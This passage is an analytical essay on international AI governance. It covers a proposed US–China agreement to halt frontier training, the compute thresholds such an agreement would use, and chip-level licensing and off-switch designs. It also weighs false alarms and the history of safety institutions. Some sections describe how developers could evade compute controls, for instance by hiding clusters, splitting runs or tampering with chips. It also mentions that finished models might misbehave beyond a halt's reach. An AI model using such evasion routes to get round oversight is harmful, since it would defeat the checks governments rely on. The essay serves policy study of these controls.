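If monitoring revealed worrying abilities, the Technical Body could pause a training run or a whole class of runs. It would also have chips switched off whenever inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for. Existing models would keep running, so the agreement would do little to stop a finished model that had started to misbehave. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that the models then in use could not obviously advance AI research much by themselves. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed now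 would have to police inference too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls.

Some of the agreement's defaults are safe. The run does not start if either country's inspectors withhold approval, and a chip stays off if nobody can verify what it is doing. Emergency changes, however, default to the looser rule. The Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so a disagreement between Washington and Beijing would undo it. Each Council member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions, which, read literally, would let either government cancel a pause the body had ordered against one of that government's own companies.

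Every country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where they could be checked. The limit for an undeclared cluster would be the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would help show whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the United States and China would keep spying on each other, as they do under nuclear treaties.

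If these measures fail, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a country five days to answer an inquiry and lets the Council call for sanctions if it confirms a violation. As a last resort, members may carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility that is developing superintelligence, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards. That threat might deter a small country, but it is less credible between the United States and China, because either would risk nuclear war by bombing the other's data centres.

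### How quickly a developer can cross a threshold

A training run's length is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips complete each second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore completes 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It finishes a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

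The table repeats the calculation for smaller clusters and for the halt agreement's lower limit. The last column gives the draft *International Agreement*'s assessment of whether other countries could find a cluster of that size.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Could others find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Probably |
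| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Perhaps not |

A training limit of 10^26 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, because breaking it within a year takes a cluster that intelligence agencies can probably find. A limit of 10^24 FLOP keeps legal models weaker, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month. A cluster of 10,000 chips could break it in three days, which is less than the five days its government has to answer an inquiry.

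The limit of 16 chips for undeclared clusters is based on the same calculation, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% use. At that rate, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so anyone patient enough could still break the rule.

### How thresholds age

These times get shorter as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3 × 10^24 in two years. After three years it would need less than 5 × 10^23, which is under the halt agreement's limit. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which is roughly the tenfold every two years mentioned earlier.

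Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. An emergency stop that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator could not rely on outsiders' figures to decide which models a threshold covered.

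Hausenloy and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold repeatedly as efficiency improves. The limit on undeclared clusters would then have to fall too. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the limit would be less than half a chip after two years, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

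Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on much more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. They call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress in one step.

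The agreement's main precedent is a 1946 US law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone created it. To enforce the new research ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which makes this monitoring plausible. The ban is still probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a better training method may be a few pages of code, and interviews would reveal less about discoveries that AI systems had made with little human help.

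### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that enforce limits on compute themselves. A national regulator or treaty body would decide how much compute anyone could use, perhaps starting with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per training run. Experts would revise the ceiling using broad ability tests, and could lower it if a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

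The simplest version, "offline licensing", works like the renewable chip certificates in Belfield's plan, except that each licence covers a set number of operations, which the chip counts. Officials can deliver licences on a physical device, so the method also works in data centres with no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate after purchase.

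This design is closer to Westinghouse's brake than the others here. The chip needs a valid licence to keep running, just as a train needs air pressure to hold its brakes off, so the chip stops if the licensing body does nothing.

The speed of the stop depends on how many operations each licence allows. Suppose each licence covers 10^21 operations. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 operations per second uses that up in 29 days. If the authority stopped issuing licences during an emergency, some chips would stop that day and others almost a month later. To stop every chip within an hour, each licence could cover only about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, and every busy chip would need a new one every hour. A million chips would send about 280 requests a second. Computers could handle that load, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks within the hour, and nobody could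 deliver licences by hand fast enough.

Licences alone do not show what a chip is computing. In a more ambitious version, manufacturers would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. Every chip would attach a receipt to its results, and the supervising processors would add up the receipts to find the total compute used for a model, then halt the run when the total reached the cap. The seal would also allow "model locking", in which the chip encrypts a finished model so that nobody can release it without a key from the oversight body. Locking would slow down thieves and hasty product launches, but the developer could still misuse the model internally.

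Other countries would check compliance by inspecting data centres and auditing the receipts. An international register would follow each chip from the factory onwards, and cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers. Governments could also limit how many chips manufacturers make, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs.

### Which of these tools exist?

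Many of the chip-based tools have been proposed but not built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 tools on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The table lists the main ones.

| Readiness | Tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud billing records, export controls, rough power monitoring | Inspections are labour-intensive, and billing records miss private data centres |
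| Needs engineering work | A register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, locating a chip by its reply time | Customers can spread their work over several companies |
| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, sealed supervising processors, built-in off-switches | Designs must resist an owner who has the chip in a laboratory |
| Speculative | A training run that starts only when several governments supply their keys | No prototype, and no agreed answer if one government fails to respond |

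The halt agreement rates higher than the Pause Button as something governments could begin soon. Its drafters rely on inspectors because they think owners could defeat today's remote monitoring, and they prefer switching chips off to relying on unproven meters. MAGIC's cloud records are also available now, though they cover only part of the industry. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could add basic licensing to existing chips through a software update within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low.

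Stronger versions would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. Work begun in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. The controls depend on the cooperation of the few companies that can make advanced chips, and Ansari thinks governments could lose that leverage between 2032 and 2036.

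An AI chip has enough room for built-in off-switches. One design spreads 10,000 of them across an Nvidia H100, each with about 40,000 transistors, and together they take up less than 1% of the chip. The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software.

No design is likely to withstand a government that attacks its own chips with specialist equipment. Ansari's more realistic standard is that tampering should cost a company more than obeying the rules, and should leave traces that inspectors can find if a government tries it. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state, but a hidden flaw built into every chip at the factory would be far more dangerous.

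Developers can also get around the rules without touching the hardware. Ansari describes a RAND analysis in which a developer could in theory disguise BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. The halt agreement starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, so slightly smaller runs would escape notice unless somebody connected them. Slowing the links between chips is also a less promising way to prevent large runs than it used to be. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual data flow between chips, at similar performance.

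### False alarms

A stop can also fail by being triggered when nothing is wrong. Suppose the world has one real AI emergency every ten years, and the warning system detects it but also gives ten false alarms a year. Over a decade, 100 of its 101 alarms, or about 99%, would be false. For half its alarms to be real, the system could give only one false alarm in ten years.

Ansari reports that programs which monitor power and network use can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cloud centres where nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a program made mistakes 5% of the time and checked 10,000 large jobs a year, one of which was illegal. It would wrongly flag about 500 legal jobs. Existing tools could easily do worse, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring alone gives false alarms.

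Nuclear early-warning systems have had the same problem. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

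In both cases people had a reason to doubt the computer. The officers in 1979 had other sensors, and Petrov knew roughly what a real attack would look like. Nobody has comparable experience of a severe loss of control over AI. But leaders can reverse a mistaken AI stop, unlike a nuclear missile launch, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. If one alarm in 101 is real, stopping every time is worthwhile as long as a real emergency would do more than 100 times as much harm as a false stop. A one-day pause in a single training run easily meets that condition. A worldwide shutdown of AI services might not, and after several false alarms companies might stop obeying stop orders.

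Independent checks can make a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real. Suppose a second check rejects 19 out of 20 false alarms and confirms 19 out of 20 real ones. The decade's 100 false alarms would fall to five, and a confirmed alarm would have about a 16% chance of being real. A third check of the same quality would raise that chance to 78%. However, the added checks take time, and together they have a nearly 10% chance of dismissing the real emergency. They must also be independent, because two monitors that rely on the same faulty power meter will make the same mistake.

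The response could become stronger as the evidence does. A single alarm might pause one training run while people investigate, but officials would need a confirmed alarm before cutting off a model that hospitals use.

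## Were earlier safety institutions built before or after disasters?

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in their March 2026 paper for Chatham House that international regimes that last "rarely emerge through foresight alone". They think such regimes more often follow systemic failures, such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack. If they are right, governments probably won't build an international failsafe for AI until after a serious incident.

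The paper's in-depth cases are all crises. They can show what governments do after a disaster, but testing the claim also requires looking at institutions that governments built, or tried to build, before the disaster they feared. Several exist, including the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The word "alone" also makes the claim hard to refute, because almost every danger has some alarming event in its past. A useful question is how much of the work people had done before the shock, and what the shock added.

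### The Moscow–Washington hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated through ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed their messages by many hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess at Moscow's intentions. Ten months later the two governments opened a direct link between their capitals. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) explains that this was their first bilateral arms control agreement.

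Someone had raised the idea by 1958, at least four years before the crisis, without success. According to the official history published with the agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), both governments proposed faster communication between leaders in 1962, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July. But both proposals belonged to drafts of a treaty on general disarmament, and the Soviets would not separate theirs from the rest. In December, after the crisis, the Americans offered the link as a separate measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the link was working by the end of August. The crisis had made both governments willing to adopt one undemanding measure without agreeing on general disarmament.

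The hotline required little of either government. They shared the cost and swapped equipment, and neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. A telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected teleprinters at each end, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader ones would follow.

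The hotline also had no predefined trigger. American negotiators suggested reserving it for emergencies but saw no need to list them in advance, so its value depended on the leaders who used it. Neither side used it in the tense weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. During the war, Moscow and Washington exchanged twenty messages as they tried to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

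### Two treaties in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government waited nearly three days to tell the world. Five months after the accident, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to report a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other organises emergency help. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called this speed unusual.

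The drafters built on earlier work. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's 1987 overview in the IAEA's bulletin, traces this work back to 1959, when the agency first planned how to help a country after a radiation accident. Four Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and in 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on emergency help and on which accidents to report. After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries drafted the two conventions in only five weeks. Some 60 countries had signed them by the time the IAEA reported to the United Nations that autumn.

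Watanabe also covers nuclear treaties that he does not connect with any accident. The IAEA issued recommendations in 1972 on protecting nuclear material from theft. Governments adopted a convention on the subject in 1979, and it entered into force just over seven years later, in 1987. Another convention, on who pays for nuclear damage, was adopted in 1963 and entered into force fourteen years later, in 1977. Ten years after that, it had just ten parties, and only two of them, Argentina and Yugoslavia, ran nuclear power stations. By comparison, the accident-reporting convention entered into force one month after it was adopted, and the assistance convention after five months.

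The conventions took different lengths of time to enter into force partly because they needed the consent of different numbers of countries. The reporting convention needed only three, while the theft convention needed 21. But the liability convention needed only five and still took fourteen years to enter into force. In the nuclear field, at least, people could write a treaty and get it adopted without a disaster to point to, but they then had to wait seven years or more for enough governments to join.

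The reporting convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It addresses the Soviet silence that had angered Western governments, but gives nobody the power to shut down a dangerous reactor. Governments adopted a separate convention on reactor safety only in 1994. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties for a country that runs its reactors badly.

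### The bankers' committee

The financial crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in assets, according to an estimate that Wilkinson and colleagues cite, and banks were failing in all the major economies at once. In November 2008, G20 leaders called for expanding an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum. Five months later, they replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

According to the FSB's own history, the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven rich countries founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. *Financial Stability Board* (2024), published by the German financial regulator BaFin, adds that they did so partly in response to the Asian financial crisis. So the body that was ready in 2008 existed partly because of an earlier, smaller crisis.

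The FSB has little formal power. Its decisions are not binding, and its members decide by consensus without voting. The FSB's accounts (2026) show an average of 38 staff and costs of 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026. Its influence comes from its members, which include the central banks and regulators that already have authority over banks at home.

That arrangement allows for an automatic trigger. Officials score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold faces closer supervision and extra capital requirements. Regulators could copy this for AI if national authorities had comparable powers over developers, but a committee like the FSB could not give them those powers.

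Wilkinson and colleagues also warn about who writes the rules after a crisis. Poorer countries hurt by the financial crisis had little say in the reforms because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them.

### Crises that changed little

In May 2017 the WannaCry program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking their files and demanding payment. More than a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service lost access to files. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher working independently stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. The program's creators had, probably by accident, built in a kill switch that shut it down if that address existed.

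After WannaCry, the British government reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Almost nothing changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. They credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits to government hackers, but UN experts had already written the relevant norms in 2015, so it could at most have reinforced them.

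COVID-19 was a far greater shock, killing more than 7 million people by official counts and 19 to 36 million by estimates of the true toll. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. But they had not settled an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria and the vaccines developed from them. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) calls the annex critical to opening the agreement for signature. In November 2026, nearly seven years after the pandemic began, no country could yet sign the treaty it had inspired. Countries were still negotiating the annex and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

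Governments did better when they changed existing rules. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which govern the WHO's declarations of international health emergencies, to add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 produced little or no lasting international architecture. The amendments weaken that conclusion but fit their broader view that crises have their effects mainly through existing institutions. Mike Ryan, a former head of the WHO's emergencies programme, told WHO members in May 2026 that health systems had often changed only in reaction to outbreaks such as SARS, Ebola and COVID-19.

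### What makes a crisis useful

Wilkinson and colleagues infer from their cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

- Nobody can plausibly deny what went wrong.
- The harm falls on all the major powers alike, so none of them can blame a rival or profit from its trouble.
- People trust the technical experts in the field.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

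The financial crisis met all four conditions. COVID-19 hurt every major power, and the WHO already existed, but governments disputed the virus's origin, politicians attacked the experts, and the WHO could not enforce its advice. Trusted experts investigated the WannaCry attack, but there was no international body to act on their findings.

The condition about harm needs some adjustment, because Chernobyl did not hurt all the major powers alike. Its fallout crossed borders but landed mostly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe. By September 1986 the Soviet Union had reported the deaths of 31 workers and firefighters. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 had killed thousands of people, nearly all of whom lived in one city. That leak led to no global treaty comparable to the two nuclear conventions, and the UN's environment programme proposed similar conventions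 for chemical accidents only after governments had adopted the nuclear ones. Harm that crosses a border may matter more than the number of deaths, at least where neighbouring governments have the influence to demand a response.

The Cuban missile crisis caused very little direct harm, but it frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev enough that their governments set up a direct telegraph line between Washington and Moscow. A near miss can therefore lead to new safeguards, provided that the people in charge feel the danger themselves and the safeguards are cheap.

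The need for existing institutions also complicates the argument that crises produce safety institutions. Somebody had to set up the IAEA and circulate its model agreements before Chernobyl, when political demand for them was lower. On Wilkinson and colleagues' own account, making use of a crisis requires considerable foresight.

### International control of the atom

In 1946, governments made their most ambitious attempt to control a dangerous technology before an arms race could begin, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this attempt. Before anyone had tested a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control. In 1946 an American committee proposed an international organisation that would control uranium and carry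 out all dangerous nuclear work itself, much as MAGIC would for AI. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN that June.

Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could still block it in the Security Council. They tested their own bomb in 1949.

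Hatz reports several explanations, including Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that froze development while one country was ahead would raise the same suspicion.

The Baruch Plan is only partly a case of foresight. It came before the nuclear arms race, but after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon could do. Governments agreed about the nuclear danger after the bombings, as they do not yet about AI, but agreement was evidently not enough to save the plan when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted different remedies.

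In December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, for an international agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. Its members would accept checks on the nuclear material they received, while the countries with nuclear weapons kept their weapons. Like the Baruch Plan, the agency came after Hiroshima, but it preceded two nuclear accidents. Within three months of its founding, a waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, and a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England.

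Governments created the agency to address a danger they foresaw, but at first it could inspect very little. Its checks became far broader after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force and required most members to declare all their nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. That discovery led governments to approve a protocol in 1997 that gave inspectors wider access.

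### Antarctica and the test ban

The Antarctic Treaty is a clearer case of an institution built before a disaster. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent in the 1940s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States suggested international administration in 1948. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, but nobody was hurt. Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in 1959, and it entered into force in 1961. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the main parties inspect any station in Antarctica at any time.

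Governments accepted such intrusive inspection partly because they had little to lose. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, its military value was slight, and the treaty set territorial claims aside without cancelling them. Frontier AI, by contrast, is already worth a great deal to the countries that have it. The treaty also worked without a permanent secretariat until 2004, which would be hard for an institution that had to respond to emergencies at any hour.

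The ban on nuclear tests took much longer. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 and outlined a worldwide network of detection posts. The UN did not adopt a comprehensive test-ban treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

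Although the treaty is not yet in force, a preparatory commission has built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean and air, and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. Governments therefore paid for monitoring without having agreed on what would happen after a test was detected.

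### The asteroid warning bodies

Two small international groups deal with asteroids that might hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and space agencies that track them, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out how to deflect one. An association of astronauts called for something similar in 2008, and a UN working group had its recommendations ready by February 2013. UN delegates were meeting in Vienna to discuss them the same week that a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Both groups began work in early 2014.

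These bodies had already been proposed when the Chelyabinsk meteor struck, though the meteor probably helped get them established. They exist to prevent an asteroid from destroying a city or a region, which has not happened in recorded history.

The warning network has the kind of written trigger that AI lacks. It issues a warning when an object more than about ten metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 met that threshold. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to about 3% before further observations ruled one out. Astronomers could raise the alarm and withdraw it with little disruption. But they cannot launch a spacecraft, and no company makes money from an incoming asteroid, so most of the politics is absent from their decisions.

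### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against Wilkinson and colleagues' claim. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments decided in 1981 to prepare a treaty. They signed a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts, in September 1987.

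British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention. The discovery alarmed the public, so both theory and observed damage influenced the Montreal Protocol. But governments still agreed to cut CFCs on the basis of a forecast. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and nobody could identify large numbers of victims.

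The Montreal Protocol also has stronger mechanisms than most of the institutions that followed disasters. It restricts trade with non-members, which gives them a reason to join. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and they soon replaced the target of halving CFC use with one of ending it. But conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and the largest producer, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell.

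Many of the substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Several countries proposed controlling them under the protocol in 2009. Chatham House uses this case to recommend drafting agreements early, because a full US-led text was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The case also shows that a draft may not need a disaster to succeed. Progress became possible partly because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs. Negotiators then won over reluctant countries by offering them later deadlines. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in 2019.

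### How long it took

The table gives the year each institution began work or, for a treaty, the year it entered into force. The last column gives the number of calendar years from the first serious proposal to that year. For the accident conventions, that proposal is the IAEA's set of model agreements. For the FSB, it is the G20's call to expand the Forum.

| Institution | Danger recognised | First proposal | Working | Shock, if any | Years taken |
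|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1954 | 1958 | 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 5 |
| Nuclear accident conventions | 1959 | 1967 | 1986–87 | Chernobyl, 1986 | 19–20 |
| Financial Stability Board | 1997 | 2008 | 2009 | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | 1 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 2003 or earlier | 2020 | Not yet | COVID-19, 2020 | 6 so far |
| Baruch Plan | 1939 | 1944 | Never | Hiroshima, 1945 | Failed |
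| IAEA | 1939 | 1953 | 1957 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 4 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1940s | 1948 | 1961 | None (shots at Hope Bay, 1952) | 13 |
| Nuclear theft convention | 1972 | 1975 | 1987 | None | 12 |
| Test-ban monitoring network | 1954 | 1958 | About 2000 | Pacific fallout, 1954 | 42 |
| Asteroid warning bodies | 1980 | 2008 | 2014 | Chelyabinsk, 2013 | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1981 | 1989 | Ozone hole, 1985 | 8 |
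| Kigali Amendment | 1997 | 2009 | 2019 | None | 10 |

*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to two Anthropic staff members, asserts that a neutral institution that states will obey has historically taken a decade to build. The letter offers no evidence, but the figure is a reasonable guess. For the seven institutions from the IAEA downwards, which governments built before or without the disaster they most feared, the median time was ten years. The shortest took four years, about as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public, and the longest took 42.

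When shocks did lead to new institutions, governments moved much faster. The hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the reporting convention took effect six months after Chernobyl, and the FSB replaced the Forum seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But all three have limited powers and cannot order anyone to stop anything. The Montreal Protocol, which forced factories to stop making profitable products, took eight years and followed no disaster. A shock seems to help most with measures that are cheap and already set out in writing. An emergency stop for AI would be expensive, and governments have not yet negotiated a written plan for one.

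### How much the cases can prove

Twelve cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. People remember institutions that lasted and disasters that led to reform, but they tend to forget proposals that governments ignored, especially when the feared disaster never came. Hatz reports similar cautions from the researchers who use nuclear history. One of them, Toby Ord, points out that history has no counterfactuals, so nobody can remove the Cuban missile crisis and see whether the hotline would still have opened in 1963.

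The dates also depend on judgement, as does the classification of cases as "before" or "after" a disaster. The IAEA took four years if counted from Eisenhower's speech, but thirteen if counted from Bohr's appeals in 1944. If Hiroshima, the Pacific fallout, the ozone hole and Chelyabinsk count as the relevant disasters, five of the seven "before" cases move to the "after" group, including the IAEA, the test-ban network and the Montreal Protocol with its amendment, and Wilkinson and colleagues' claim looks strong. If only the full disaster that people feared counts, the hotline moves from "after" to "before", since the nuclear war it was meant to prevent never happened.

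Successful prevention is also hard to recognise. If the Montreal Protocol had stopped CFCs before a hole appeared in the ozone layer, some people would now say the danger had been exaggerated. A list of regimes that followed disasters therefore tends to understate what foresight achieved.

Crises that produced no institution bias the picture in the other direction. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier, and the leak was evidence that it was breaking the ban. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating inspections for the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors. A government or company that hid a serious AI incident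 could likewise keep it from creating political support for a new institution.

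## Why have governments not built one for AI?

Governments have sometimes built a safety institution before the disaster they feared, though it usually took them about ten years. For AI, they have had detailed designs since 2023 but have not begun to negotiate a body with real powers. They face six obstacles: rivalry between the United States and China, refusal to accept intrusive inspections, weak international bodies, rules that require consensus, doubts about the danger, and fear of losing economic growth. A better-designed agreement could reduce some of these obstacles, but others come from what governments and companies want.

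### The tragedy of AI governance

In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Simon Chesterman argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those who most want regulation have the least leverage. Chesterman, a Singapore law professor, co-wrote the July 2026 call for an international AI agency.

Companies have the most direct leverage over AI, because they build the models and can switch them off. Universities released most new machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant ones that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Companies profit from releasing stronger models, and Chesterman suspects that the largest ask for regulation partly because it would raise their competitors' costs. Governments have legal power over the companies but worry that strict rules would drive the industry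 abroad. Worldwide rules would remove that worry, but governments have a poor record of agreeing on them, as climate negotiations have shown.

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. A country whose hospitals rely on an AI model from a Californian company has good reason to want an emergency stop, but it has no authority over the company and little to offer the US government in exchange for one.

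Some company leaders have become more cautious since Chesterman wrote the article, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman also cut back OpenAI's development. Both acted voluntarily, and neither can make competitors slow down. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

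### Two states and one failsafe

To illustrate the mismatch, suppose two states, A and B, could build a failsafe that costs 10 and is worth 8 to each. If they share the cost, each pays 5 and comes out 3 ahead. If A builds it alone, A loses 2 and B gains 8, because B gets the protection without paying. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
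| A builds | 3, 3 | −2, 8 |
| A does not build | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by not building, whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 3 if B builds, and 0 instead of −2 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so neither builds, and each misses a gain of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines as a situation where each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone refuses.

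A treaty can change each state's choice if it binds neither state until both have ratified it. If A ratifies and B does not, A has no obligations and gets 0, the same as if it had stayed out. If B ratifies too, A gets 3. A therefore loses nothing by ratifying and may gain. A also cannot free-ride by staying out, because B will not build alone.

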